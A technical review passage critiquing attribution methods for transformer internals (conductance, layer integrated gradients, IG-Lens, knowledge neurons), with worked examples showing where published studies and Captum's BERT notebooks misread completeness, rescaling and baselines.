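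Captum nevertheless calculates the convergence gap for both LIG and conductance as if every layer were a cut. It compares the sum of the scores with the target's value on the input minus its value on the baseline. In the example, the reported gap would be 1 for LIG and 2 for conductance even if the integrals were exact, so adding steps would not reduce it.

A better check for LIG is to run the model once more on the actual input, with the block's output replaced by its baseline value. The scores should sum to the resulting drop in the target. For conductance, one can calculate the bypass term from the same gradients and check that the conductance and bypass terms add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

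The assumption that completeness holds for "any single hidden layer" dates back to the original conductance paper, by Dhamdhere and colleagues. It is true of the full layers they studied but not of a block with a residual connection around it.

Scores for different blocks also overlap. Suppose that each of three blocks outputs a copy of the stream it receives, so that an input of 1 becomes 2, then 4, then 8. A route from the input to the target can pass through or bypass each block, so there are eight routes, and each contributes 1 to the final 8.

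| What gets the score | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stream after the block | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| The block's output, by conductance or LIG | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| The block's direct addition to the final stream | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Each block lies on four of the eight routes, so it scores 4. The scores add up to more than 8 because half of the routes pass through more than one block. The last row counts only what each block writes directly into the final stream. Those values add up to 8 when the 1 that comes straight from the embedding is included. By that measure, the third block matters four times as much as the first, although removing either one halves the output.

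Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, found that the most influential routes they traced through BERT mostly used the skip connections around attention. They traced a route from each input word to the output, using gradients averaged along a straight path from the embedding of BERT's mask token. At each layer, a greedy search chose a position and then either one attention head or the skip connection. Skip connections made up 75.4 per cent of these choices across several grammar tasks and a sentiment task. In one grammar example, information about whether "farmers" was plural passed through skip connections until an attention head picked it up in the last layer.

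The figure counts the search's choices and does not measure how much of the target's change bypasses attention. The search compares the skip connection with one head at a time, so it can choose the skip connection even when the heads together carry more of the change. Lu and colleagues also do not separate the MLP blocks from the skip connections around them.

### Dominant layers in the brain study

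The brain study by Rahimi and colleagues ranks layers by conductance at the MLP blocks of GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2. For each word and layer, the researchers average the word's scores over the ten windows that contain it. The layer with the highest average is the word's "dominant" layer. A layer's importance is the share of words for which it is dominant.

The study compares this count with one from the brain recordings. For each voxel, a small measured region of the brain, it finds the layer whose conductance best predicts the voxel's activity, then counts the voxels matched to each layer. Both counts were high in early and late layers and low in middle layers. Their correlation across layers was 0.87 for GPT-2, 0.84 for Phi-2 and 0.91 for Llama 2. The study concludes that layers important to the model's predictions also tend to align better with brain activity.

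The problem is that the study measures importance with the position study's procedure, which rescales the scores at each layer. With ten words per window, the average score is then 0.1 at every layer, regardless of how much the layer contributes. A word's dominant layer is therefore the one where its share is largest compared with those of neighbouring words. MLP blocks, unlike the full stream, have different totals, but rescaling removes these differences. If a block's positive and negative scores nearly cancel, dividing by their small total also inflates every share.

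The last layer shows how misleading this can be. All of its attribution goes to the last word of each window, so every word averages 0.1 there. The last layer can therefore be dominant only for words that average 0.1 or less in every earlier layer. Rahimi and colleagues describe much the same mechanism, noting that the last layer is dominant for words that had low conductance in earlier layers. In a four-layer model, a word with averages of 0.07, 0.09 and 0.08 in the first three layers would count towards the last layer's importance even if the last MLP block barely affected the prediction.

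The two counts might also correlate simply because both reflect how much a layer's scores vary. A layer whose shares vary widely between words will have the highest score for many of them, and the same layer gives a regression more variation to use when it predicts brain activity.

Most of the correlation's strength comes from the first and last three layers. Without them, it falls to 0.45 for Phi-2 and 0.57 for Llama 2. The researchers also did not repeat their control for sound and speech rate at each layer, which matters because the last layer's scores mostly track speech rate. The dominant-layer counts show at what depth particular words stand out from their neighbours, but not how much each MLP block contributes to the prediction. Measuring that would require the unscaled totals or the effect of patching each block.

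### Choosing vision-language models by block conductance

In *Model-Specific Task Similarity for Vision-Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use block scores to predict which of 48 models will do best on a new image dataset. The models resemble CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors and labels an image with the text whose vector is closest in direction.

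The method divides each model's image encoder into blocks and computes conductance at each block's output. The target is the length of the image's vector, so the method needs no labels. A block's score is the mean absolute conductance over every entry of its output, averaged over a few images. The block scores together form a profile of the dataset for that model.

The method then compares the new dataset's profile with the profiles of 20 datasets for which the models' rankings are available. With $v_i$ for block $i$'s score on the new dataset and $u_i$ for its score on an old one, the distance between the datasets is

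$$D = \sum_i a_i\,\frac{|v_i - u_i|}{|v_i|},$$

where the weights $a_i$ are larger for blocks with higher scores on the new dataset. (The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) A model's predicted rank is the average of its ranks on the old datasets, with more weight on those at a smaller distance.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 21 datasets, treating each in turn as the new one and using one image from it and 25 from each of the others. The table compares the results with SWAB, an earlier method based on text descriptions of the tasks. NDCG ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for rankings that put the best models first.

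| Measure | SWAB | Block conductance |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG, only models in both the predicted and true top five | 0.616 | 0.707 |
| Rank correlation among the same models | 0.318 | 0.365 |
| NDCG of the predicted top five, all models eligible | 0.828 | 0.833 |
| Share of datasets with the best model ranked first | 0.381 | 0.476 |

The paper's headline improvement of about 15 per cent comes from the first row. That row's measure counts only models that appear in both top fives, and is zero if there are fewer than two such models. On the standard version of the measure, in the third row, the lead almost disappears. The figures in the last row correspond to 10 of the 21 datasets against 8.

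In a vision transformer, the output of a complete block is the residual stream, so the signed scores would have the same total at every block. The differences between blocks come from taking the mean absolute value, which depends on how much the scores cancel and how many entries the output has. In a standard ResNet-50, an image network that some of these models use, the last stage's output has one eighth as many entries as the first stage's. If the two had equal absolute totals, the last stage's mean absolute value would be eight times as large.

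This affects the weights in the distance formula, which compare different blocks, but not the fractions, which each compare one block with itself on two datasets. Giving every block the same weight lowered the first measure from 0.707 to 0.625, so the weights help to predict rankings. That does not show that heavily weighted blocks are critical to the task, as the paper interprets them. The target is also only distantly related to the task, because CLIP-style models ignore the length of an image's vector when they match it to a text.

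The profiles are weak evidence of similarity between tasks. For five models, Yang and colleagues measured how well the distance between two datasets' profiles correlated with the difference in the model's accuracy on them. The correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.13, which was still better than the text-based alternative. The method is also slow. Processing one new image with all 48 models took about 11 hours, while running the models normally on five labelled images took less than three hours.

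### IG-Lens and the logit lens

IG-Lens tries to divide a token's probability among the layers. It builds on the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The result is a probability for every token at each layer.

Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, writes $f(h)$ for the probability of the chosen token when one reads it from a stream vector $h$ in this way. The path starts at a baseline vector $h_{L_0}$, an average of hidden states over the sequence. It then runs in straight lines through the stream vectors at a chosen list of layers, $h_{L_1}, h_{L_2}, \dots$, and ends at the final layer, $h_{L_k}$. Each layer gets the integral over the segment that ends there:

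$$\text{IG}_{L_j} = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(h_{L_{j-1}} + \alpha(h_{L_j} - h_{L_{j-1}})\big)\cdot(h_{L_j} - h_{L_{j-1}})\,d\alpha = f(h_{L_j}) - f(h_{L_{j-1}}).$$

When one adds up the segments, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{IG}_{L_j} = f(h_{L_k}) - f(h_{L_0}).$$

Each layer's score is therefore the difference between two successive logit-lens readings, with the baseline's reading as the starting point. The integral adds no information, since any path between the same two vectors would give the same score. The default calculation uses no gradients. It adds up the changes in $f$ over small steps, and the intermediate values cancel, so 4 steps and 64 steps give the same answer, as would a single step.

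In Nguyen's example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with 16 layers, answers the question "What is the capital of Vietnam?" with "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The table shows five of the answer's tokens. The paper's table leaves out layer 16, but that layer's values can be calculated from the row totals.

| Token | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
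| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 12 |
| Vietnam | 0.504 | 0.041 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.119 | 12 |
| is | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 13 |
| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 15 |
| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 | 16 |

The onset is the first layer at which the running total of absolute scores reaches a fixed fraction, apparently half, of the overall total. Since the list of layers starts at 12, the first column covers everything between the baseline and layer 12. An onset of 12 for "capital" therefore means only that the token was readable with the lens by layer 12, and possibly much earlier.

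The scores inherit the logit lens's errors. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens systematically gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does, and that this bias lasts until the very end of the network. The paper introduced the tuned lens, which first passes each layer's residual stream through a trained linear correction. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in early layers, rarer tokens dominate the logit lens's top predictions, probably because they make up most of the vocabulary, while common tokens dominate the tuned lens's.

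The choice of lens can change how much credit each layer gets. *Darkness Visible* (2026) measured how often each lens's top prediction was correct, using about 205,000 tokens and a 12-layer model. Both lenses reached 39.0 per cent at the last layer. Two layers earlier, the logit lens was at 29.5 per cent and the tuned lens at 34.9. Taking differences, as IG-Lens does, would credit the last two layers with 9.5 percentage points under the logit lens, but only 4.1 under the tuned lens. Both sets of differences add up exactly, so completeness can't show which lens is right.

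Using probability as the target also gives higher scores to layers that act while the outcome is uncertain. A layer that multiplies the odds of a token by 49 scores 0.48 if the token's probability starts at 2 per cent, since the probability rises to 50 per cent, but only 0.04 if it starts at 96 per cent.

A more basic limit is that the lens shows what one can read from the stream, which may differ from what later layers use. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information they rely on may never appear as a top token. In the Space Needle experiment, restoring early MLP blocks at the tokens of the name recovered much of the probability of "Seattle". IG-Lens at the last position would give those blocks no credit and would instead credit whichever later layers made "Seattle" readable there. Nguyen acknowledges that the method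 leaves out effects that pass through later blocks.

However, conductance uses one baseline, at the model's input, and the scores within each full layer add up to the total change in the target, whether the target is a logit or a probability. The paper is mistaken in saying that conductance gives each layer its own baseline and that the layers' scores therefore don't add up to the total change.

It is true that these totals do not divide the change between layers, but conductance can do that too. The final stream is the sum of the embeddings $r_0$ and the outputs $b_l$ of all the blocks. With $g$ for the gradient of the target with respect to the final stream,

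$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 g\cdot\frac{dr_0}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha + \sum_l \int_0^1 g\cdot\frac{db_l}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

This gives each block an exact share of the change in probability, including the effects of the softmax and the final normalisation. Like the last row of the three-block table, it counts only what each block adds directly to the final residual stream, but it does not require reading predictions from intermediate layers.

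The paper has no experiments that test whether the onset layers are meaningful. Its numerical checks confirm only that the scores add up. For later work, Nguyen proposes testing whether harder tokens have later onsets, and whether ablating or patching a token's onset layer lowers that token's probability more than changing other layers does. Nguyen plans to compare IG-Lens with onsets taken directly from the logit lens. Since both use the same readings, any advantage would have to come from the rule for choosing the onset layer.

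## Scores at internal positions and scores for input tokens

Summing a layer's scores at each token position gives one number per token, as input attribution does, but the two sets of numbers mean different things. Before the first attention block, the vector at a position depends only on the token there. After it, the vector also holds information from other tokens, so a high score shows where information is at that depth, not which token supplied it.

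Scores at internal positions differ most from scores for input tokens at the end of the network, where the last position has all the attribution for a next-token prediction, even if the last word is "the" and has almost no effect on the prediction.

### Two sets of totals from one matrix

Per-input conductance connects the two kinds of score. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, $h_p$ the stream vector at position $p$ in some layer, and $g_p$ the gradient of the target with respect to $h_p$. The part of token $i$'s attribution that passes through position $p$ is

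$$M_{ip} = \int_0^1 g_p \cdot \left[\frac{\partial h_p}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i)\right] d\alpha.$$

Suppose that a model reads "The keys on the cabinet", and the target is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". In a middle layer, the matrix might look like this, leaving out the other tokens, which score zero:

| | At the position of "keys" | At the position of "cabinet" | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|
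| From the word "keys" | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| From the word "cabinet" | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Position score | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The row totals are the integrated gradients of the words, and the column totals are the conductances of the positions. The word "cabinet" lowers the target by 2, but its position has a score of +1 because attention has already moved 3 of the 5 points from "keys" to that position. At the embedding layer, every entry off the diagonal is zero, so the two sets of totals are the same. Just before the output, only the "cabinet" column is left. Its entries are the input scores, 5 and −2, which add up to 3.

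The row totals are the same at every depth because the full residual stream is a cut. By this measure, a word's importance stays the same across layers, and only the positions that carry its effect change. A position's score equals its own token's input score plus the credit that arrives from other tokens, minus the credit that leaves for other positions. The two scores can match despite heavy mixing, for example when two tokens swap equal amounts of credit.

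Forward-mode differentiation makes the matrix practical to compute. It finds how every activation changes when the input moves in a given direction. At each step of the path, one forward-mode pass per input token gives that token's effect on every position in every layer, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. A 50-token prompt needs 50 forward-mode passes per step. LIG at a hidden layer can't provide the rows, because it keeps the model's input fixed.

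### The heat maps in Captum's BERT notebook

Captum's question-answering notebook computes conductance at the output of each of BERT's 12 layers, sums it for each token and plots the sums as a heat map of tokens against layers. For the start of the answer, the commentary reports that "what" gains attribution from layer one to layer nine and then slowly loses it. It describes the attribution to "em" as remarkably high in the last three layers, and the attribution to "to", where the answer starts, as relatively high in the last two. For the end of the answer, it reports high scores for "what" in the last 11 layers and positive scores for "kinds", where the answer ends, in every layer, especially the last two.

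The notebook adds the position and segment embeddings twice in this calculation. The maps would be hard to interpret even without this error, partly because the code divides each layer's token scores by their Euclidean norm, which depends on how the credit is spread across tokens. Suppose that "what" has a raw score of 2 in two layers. In the first layer, two other tokens score 4 and −2, so the norm is 4.9 and the map shows 0.41 for "what". In the second, a single other token scores 2, so the norm is 2.8 and the map shows 0.71. The score for "what" appears to rise sharply on the map, although its raw score is unchanged and the total is 4 in both layers.

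The reported rise in the score for "what" up to layer nine could therefore be partly an effect of rescaling. If the raw score at that position also rose, the increase must have come from other words, because the word's own contribution to the target is the same at every depth.

The late rise of "to" and "kinds" follows from the architecture. BERT's answer layer computes a token's start and end scores from the last layer's vector at that token alone. If the target were the start score of "to", all the credit in the last layer would be at "to", whatever the model had learned, and the same is true of "kinds" and its end score. We can tell when the relevant information arrived at these positions only from the earlier layers.

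The notebook's actual target is the highest start score at any position. At each point on the path, only the position with the highest score has a nonzero gradient in the last layer. A position's conductance in that layer is therefore the change in its start score over the parts of the path where that score is the highest.

For example, suppose that the start score of "em" rises steadily from 1 to 3 along the path, while that of "to" rises from −1 to 5. They cross halfway, at 2. The maximum rises from 1 to 5, a rise of 4 points, of which "em" gets 1 and "to" gets 3. If the target were the start score of "to", then "to" would get 6 points and "em" would get none.

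If "em" has a high score in the last layer, it must have had the highest start score for some blends of padding and text. The last-layer score doesn't show that the model used "em" to choose "to". Similarly, if "what", a word in the question, has a high last-layer score for the end of the answer, it must have had the highest end score for part of the path.

The notebook also plots the raw scores of the individual coordinates at "kinds". Their spread shrinks with depth and almost disappears for the start of the answer, but stays about the same for the end. Rescaling does not affect these plots, but the architecture explains the contrast in the last layer, where the vector at "kinds" can affect the start target only while "kinds" has the maximum. The colours of the start and end maps aren't comparable, because the code fits each map's colour scale to that map's own lowest and highest values.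 The darker colours of the start map therefore don't support the commentary's inference that fewer tokens contribute positively to the start.

The second part of Captum's tutorial repeats the calculation on the same sentence but passes only the word vectors to the model, which avoids adding the other embeddings twice. The score for "What" now rises until layer ten. The commentary highlights "important" in layers five and six and no longer mentions "em". The late rise of "to" and "kinds" necessarily remains. The differences could come from the corrected embeddings or from a difference in the model, since each notebook loads a BERT model that the user has fine-tuned.

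The second notebook also computes scores for the last layer's attention weights. It describes these scores as more meaningful than the weights themselves, partly because the weights are high along the diagonal, where each token attends to itself, and the scores are not. But scores in the last layer cannot fill the diagonal, because a position's attention weights there can affect the target only while that position holds the maximum. Most rows of the score matrix must therefore be zero.

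### How much attention mixes tokens

Position scores and input scores can differ widely only if attention mixes tokens heavily. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT with a method they call hidden token attribution. It defines the share of input token $i$ in the vector at position $p$ as

$$c_{ip} = \frac{\lVert \partial h_p/\partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_p/\partial x_k \rVert},$$

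where the double bars stand for the size of the matrix of derivatives. They applied it to 408 pairs of sentences with an average of 58 tokens per pair.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a position's own token | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Positions where another token has the largest share | 0% | 18% | 30% |

With 58 tokens, an equal split would give each one 1.7 per cent, so a position's own token still has about six times an equal share in the final layer. Most of the rest comes from nearby words at every depth, although distant words contribute more in later layers. The exception is the special token at the start of the input, which draws mostly on the tokens around the boundary between the two sentences, probably because BERT was trained partly to use this token to judge whether the second sentence followed the first.

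These shares measure sensitivity and involve neither a target nor a baseline. A vector may respond mostly to its context even when the model's answer depends only on the part of the vector that represents its own word. The method also uses a single gradient, so it gives a small share to any token whose effect has saturated. Multiplying these derivatives by the change in the input and the gradient of the target, and averaging the product along the path, gives the matrix $M$.

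Mixing does not erase a token's identity. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn last-layer vectors back into input embeddings, and 93 per cent of the time its output was closer to the correct embedding than to any other in the same input. The input embeddings include position vectors, so the map could have identified some tokens by position. The paper cites evidence that BERT discards much of its position information after layer three, which suggests that position is not the whole explanation.

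A share of about 10 per cent is compatible with 93 per cent recovery, because a small trace can be enough to pick one token out of 58. So being able to read "kinds" from a vector doesn't show that the credit at that position came from the word "kinds".

### Following a word through several layers

The influence patterns of Lu and colleagues follow a word's effect through one position per layer. If a pattern has a single internal position, its influence times the change in the word's embedding is one entry of the matrix $M$. Lu and colleagues note that this case reduces to conductance. For a longer pattern, the influence is the product of the derivatives between successive positions, computed at each point on the path and then averaged over those points.

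Some of the patterns show how credit from one word ends up at another word's position. In sentences with a plural subject, such as "the farmers that the guard likes are young", the strongest route from "that" joined the subject's position in the second-to-last layer. A score for the subject's position in that layer would include credit from "that". The routes from the two words met in an internal layer in "not bad" but not in "not good". In "not bad", the word "bad" had a large positive influence on the correct, positive label.

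However, a single route leaves out most of the effect. The patterns carried between 22 and 33 per cent of the positive influence in six grammar tasks, and only 7 per cent in a sentiment task, which used a larger model.

To test the patterns, Lu and colleagues kept the vectors at the chosen positions in each layer and replaced all the others with zeros. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of positions chosen by conductance, internal influence, attention weights or chance. The table shows the accuracy of the reduced models.

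| Positions kept | Subject–verb agreement (four tasks) | Reflexive pronouns, number | Reflexive pronouns, gender | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence patterns | 0.96–1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Conductance | 0.88–0.93 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Internal influence | 0.50–0.71 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Attention weights | 0.49–0.63 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Random | 0.55–0.60 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
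| All (the full model) | 0.96–1.00 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Conductance did far better than attention weights, which were hardly better than chance. The patterns did better still, but on reflexive pronouns they also did much better than the full model. In the grammar tasks, the target is the correct word's logit minus the wrong word's, and the test keeps only the patterns of words that raise this difference. This removes evidence for the wrong answer, so high accuracy shows that the kept positions are enough to produce the right answer, but it doesn't show that the reduced model behaves like the original.

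### Integrated gradients across a single layer

A more recent approach measures mixing one layer at a time. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, use integrated gradients to score how much each token vector entering a layer of BERT-base contributes to each token vector leaving it. (Their abbreviation stands for "layer-wise integrated gradients", which is not the method called LIG here.)

Integrated gradients needs a single number as its target, but the output at position $j$ is a vector. They use the distance that the output has moved from its value on the baseline. With $h_j^{\text{out}}(\alpha)$ for the output at step $\alpha$ of the path, the target is

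$$L_j(\alpha) = \lVert h_j^{\text{out}}(\alpha) - h_j^{\text{out}}(0) \rVert.$$

By completeness, the scores of the incoming tokens add up to the total distance, $L_j(1)$. Dividing each score by that distance gives shares that add up to 1. A positive share means a token moved the output further from its baseline value. The direction of the movement doesn't matter, so a token can have a large share even if the change it made doesn't affect later layers.

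One baseline sets every incoming vector to zero. Another replaces every incoming vector with a copy of the vector at position $j$, so that the scores measure what the other tokens add. With the second baseline, all the value vectors in an attention head are the same at the start of the path, so the head outputs that value vector however the attention weights are divided. The vector at $j$ is the same at both ends of the path, so its own score is exactly zero. In some runs, the researchers fill in this score using either its size under the zero baseline or the token's attention weight on itself, and then rescale the other scores.

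They also split the layer into two stages. The first goes from the incoming vectors to the output of each attention head, and the second, which includes the MLP block, goes from the heads to the layer's output. Multiplying the shares from the two stages and summing over heads gives a second estimate of how much each token contributed. On 1,700 sentences, using 32 steps, they measured the Euclidean distance between this estimate and the shares computed for the whole layer at once.

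| Baseline for the whole layer | Smallest distance | Third-smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0.769 | 0.777 |
| Copies of the vector at $j$ | 0.214 | 0.239 |
| Copies, with the token's own share filled in | 0.784 | 0.791 |

Changing the baseline for the second stage changed these distances by at most about 0.001, while changing it for the attention stage had a larger effect. Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing distances between rows, because each row has its own reference and scale.

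However, the low figure in the middle row may show good agreement mainly because the comparison leaves out the hardest part, which is how much of a token's vector comes from the token itself. The second stage keeps the residual connection at its actual value, so the two-stage estimate omits a token's direct contribution to its own position. The whole-layer calculation with a zero baseline includes it. When the baseline consists of copies of the vector at $j$, the residual connection at $j$ carries the same vector throughout the path, so the omission makes no difference. Filling in the token's own share from the zero-baseline result brings the problem back.

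Even 0.214 is hard to judge by itself. It would be a serious disagreement if the credit were spread evenly over 25 tokens, since each list of shares would then have a Euclidean length of only 0.2, but it would be fairly small if one or two tokens held most of the credit. Numerical error could also affect the zero-baseline results, because BERT normalises its vectors within each layer. This largely cancels their overall size, so much of the output's movement away from a zero baseline may happen in the first few steps.

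In one example sentence, the whole-layer scores with a zero baseline were mostly local in the first layer. Around the fifth layer, "the firm's drop in net" received credit from the distant phrase "a decline of 19%", and in the last three layers the credit was spread more evenly. This roughly fits the growth in distant contributions that Brunner and colleagues measured, but Suzuki and colleagues present the example only as an illustration.

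These scores compare two descriptions of the same layer and don't show whether internal scores agree with input scores. Multiplying the matrices of all 12 layers to trace the output back to the words would not generally give the words' integrated gradients. Each matrix describes how a vector moves from that layer's own baseline, while input attribution is for a single number at the end of the network. Averaging each layer's derivatives before multiplying them also gives a different result from multiplying them at each point on a shared path and then averaging.

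### Six methods on a clinical model

In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) applied six attribution methods to the 22nd and last layer of ModernBERT, a newer encoder in the BERT family. They had fine-tuned the model to detect cognitive impairment from text generated from patients' records. The main text lists the methods as feature ablation, raw activations, conductance, gradient SHAP (which averages gradients over random baselines), LIG, and gradient times activation. The appendix lists a version of DeepLIFT instead of conductance.

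The paper describes the variability between methods as high and trains another network to combine their scores. However, its main results rate each method separately on how sparse its scores are and how stable they are under small changes to the input. Neither measure shows how much the methods agree, since two equally sparse methods can highlight different tokens.

If two methods give scores that differ in sparseness, they disagree to some extent. On a scale where 1 means that all the credit is in one place, the sparseness of the scores for healthy patients was 0.43 with integrated gradients and 0.25 with gradient times activation. Little computation remains after the last layer, so methods that share a target and a baseline should give similar scores there. Some of the disagreement probably comes from different baselines, and raw activations do not depend on the target.

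The researchers then repeated the analysis on features from a sparse autoencoder. The score for integrated gradients fell from 0.43 to 0.06, which they interpreted as a gain in stability. However, these figures appear to be sparseness scores, and they treat higher sparseness as better.

Mamalakis and colleagues want to know which parts of a patient's record matter, and they suggest using the scores to find a minimal set of cognitive tests. For this they need scores for the input text, so they carry the scores of the hidden features back to the input. With $\psi_i$ for the importance of feature $a_i$, they define the score of input coordinate $k$ as

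$$\Phi_k = \sum_i \psi_i\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_k}.$$

They justify this by the chain rule, but the formula uses the feature's importance score where the chain rule uses the gradient of the target with respect to the feature. Suppose that a feature is $a = 2x$, the target is $3a$, and $x$ goes from 0 to 1. The target rises by 6, so the feature's importance score and the correct score for $x$ are both 6. The formula gives $x$ a score of $6 \times 2 = 12$. If the network instead computed $a = 20x$ and a target of $0.3a$, its output would be the same, but the formula would give 120.

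Per-input conductance avoids this error because it uses the target's gradient at the feature instead of the feature's score. It gives 6 in both versions of the example.

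## Attribution to individual MLP neurons

A score for a single MLP neuron is easier to check than a score for a layer or a token position, because researchers can switch the neuron off and see whether the prediction changes. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind particular facts in BERT, and many studies of individual neurons use their method. The neurons they found affect the model's answers, but it is much less clear that those neurons store the facts.

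### How the method finds a fact's neurons

Each prompt leaves a blank for the answer, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___". The target is the probability $P$ that BERT gives to the correct word. If a neuron's normal activation is $n_i$, its score is

$$\text{Attr}_i = n_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P}{\partial n_i}(\alpha n_i)\,d\alpha,$$

so the baseline is an activation of zero. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps. They score only the neurons at the blank, of which BERT-base has 3,072 in each of its 12 layers.

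Some neurons score highly because they respond to a prompt's grammar or to particular words in it. To filter these out, the method takes about nine paraphrases of each fact and, for each paraphrase, keeps the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score. It then keeps only the neurons that pass in more than 70 per cent of the paraphrases, adjusting this percentage until facts have between two and five neurons on average. The final average of 4.13 is therefore not evidence that BERT needs only about four neurons for a fact, because the percentage was adjusted to put the average in that range.

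Most of the selected neurons were in the top layers. In the Space Needle experiment, restoring early MLP blocks at the name's tokens recovered much of the correct answer. The two results are compatible because the first method scored only neurons at the blank, so it couldn't have found any at the name.

Other researchers have reused the formula widely. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) applies it to image models, also with 20 steps, and selects the five highest-scoring neurons for each image. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) adapts the formula to look for neurons that express the same fact in several languages.

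### One neuron or a whole layer

As written, the formula varies one neuron's activation and holds the others fixed, so integrating would be a slow way to measure the effect of setting that neuron to zero.

The running time suggests that the calculation moves all the neurons of a layer together, rather than each neuron separately. Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds per fact on V100 graphics cards. Moving each neuron separately would take 36,864 neurons × 20 steps × 9 prompts, or about 6.6 million gradient evaluations per fact. That would be about 500,000 evaluations a second, far too many for this model and hardware. Moving a layer's neurons together takes 12 layers × 20 steps × 9 prompts, or 2,160 evaluations per fact. That is about 160 a second, which is plausible.

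If so, the method is LIG applied to an MLP block's hidden layer at one token position, with zero as the baseline. Each layer's scores add up to the drop in probability from setting all of that layer's neurons at the blank to zero. They don't add up to the whole change between two inputs, because the block's hidden layer is not a cut.

The distinction matters when neurons can substitute for each other. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 and a baseline of 0, and the target is $\min(n_1 + n_2, 1)$. If only one neuron moves from its baseline, the sum never falls below 1, so the gradient is zero and that neuron scores 0. If both move together, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path, and each neuron scores 1/2. Both neurons therefore get credit on the joint path, although switching off either one alone would not change the target.

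Conductance gives a score of zero to a neuron whose activation stays the same along the whole path from a baseline text to the actual text. With a baseline of zero activation, the same neuron can score highly just because it is active.

### Suppressing and doubling the neurons

Dai and colleagues tested the method on 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, such as "is the capital of". For comparison, they ran the same selection procedure using each neuron's activation as its score. They then set the activations of each fact's selected neurons to zero or doubled them, and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer.

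| | Selected by attribution | Selected by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in probability when suppressed | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Average activation on texts with subject and answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
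| Average activation on texts with the subject only | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Average activation on random texts | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The neurons selected by activation fire on almost any text, which explains why they hardly matter to particular facts and makes them a weak baseline. Gradient times activation would have been a stronger baseline because it also takes the target into account.

These neurons have an average activation of −0.018 on random texts, which supports using zero as the baseline. Because they are normally close to zero, suppressing them puts the model in a fairly ordinary state. Doubling their activations is a different kind of test because it goes beyond the end of the integration path, where the scores come with no guarantee. Doubling raised the probability by about as much as suppression lowered it, which suggests that the effect is roughly linear over this range. If so, integration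 adds little to a single gradient.

Paraphrases of a fact share its answer as well as its meaning, so the method would also select a neuron that promoted the word "Dublin" in every context. The activations are some evidence that the selected neurons don't do this. The two neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", but 1.27 on a sentence about Dublin as an iconic destination, with "Dublin" blanked out both times. But these are extreme examples from the ranking, so a better test would compare many pairs of different facts with the same answer.

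Developers repeated the suppression and doubling tests on uncased BERT-base in an open-source repository called *knowledge neurons*. Their results look broadly similar, except that suppression affected unrelated facts somewhat more. They suspect that some of their "unrelated" prompts expressed the same fact.

### Editing facts through their neurons

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' rows in the down projection. With $t$ for the embedding of the old answer and $t'$ for that of the new one, they replaced each selected row $w_i$ with

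$$w_i - t + 8t'.$$

BERT stopped giving its original answer for 48.5 per cent of the facts and gave the new answer for 34.4 per cent. Editing the same number of random neurons changed 4.7 per cent of the answers and never produced the new answer.

The random neurons are a poor control. The edit adds $n_i(8t' - t)$ to the residual stream, so it does nothing if the neuron is off, and most random neurons probably are. BERT also uses its word embeddings to score candidate answers, so adding a large multiple of $t'$ near the top of the network promotes the new answer directly. Editing any strongly active neuron might therefore have worked, even one unrelated to the old fact. The selected neurons are, however, off for most other texts, which limits the damage elsewhere.

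In another test, they tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the rows of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among each relation's facts. They measured the effect with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely answers the model is choosing between.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
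| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
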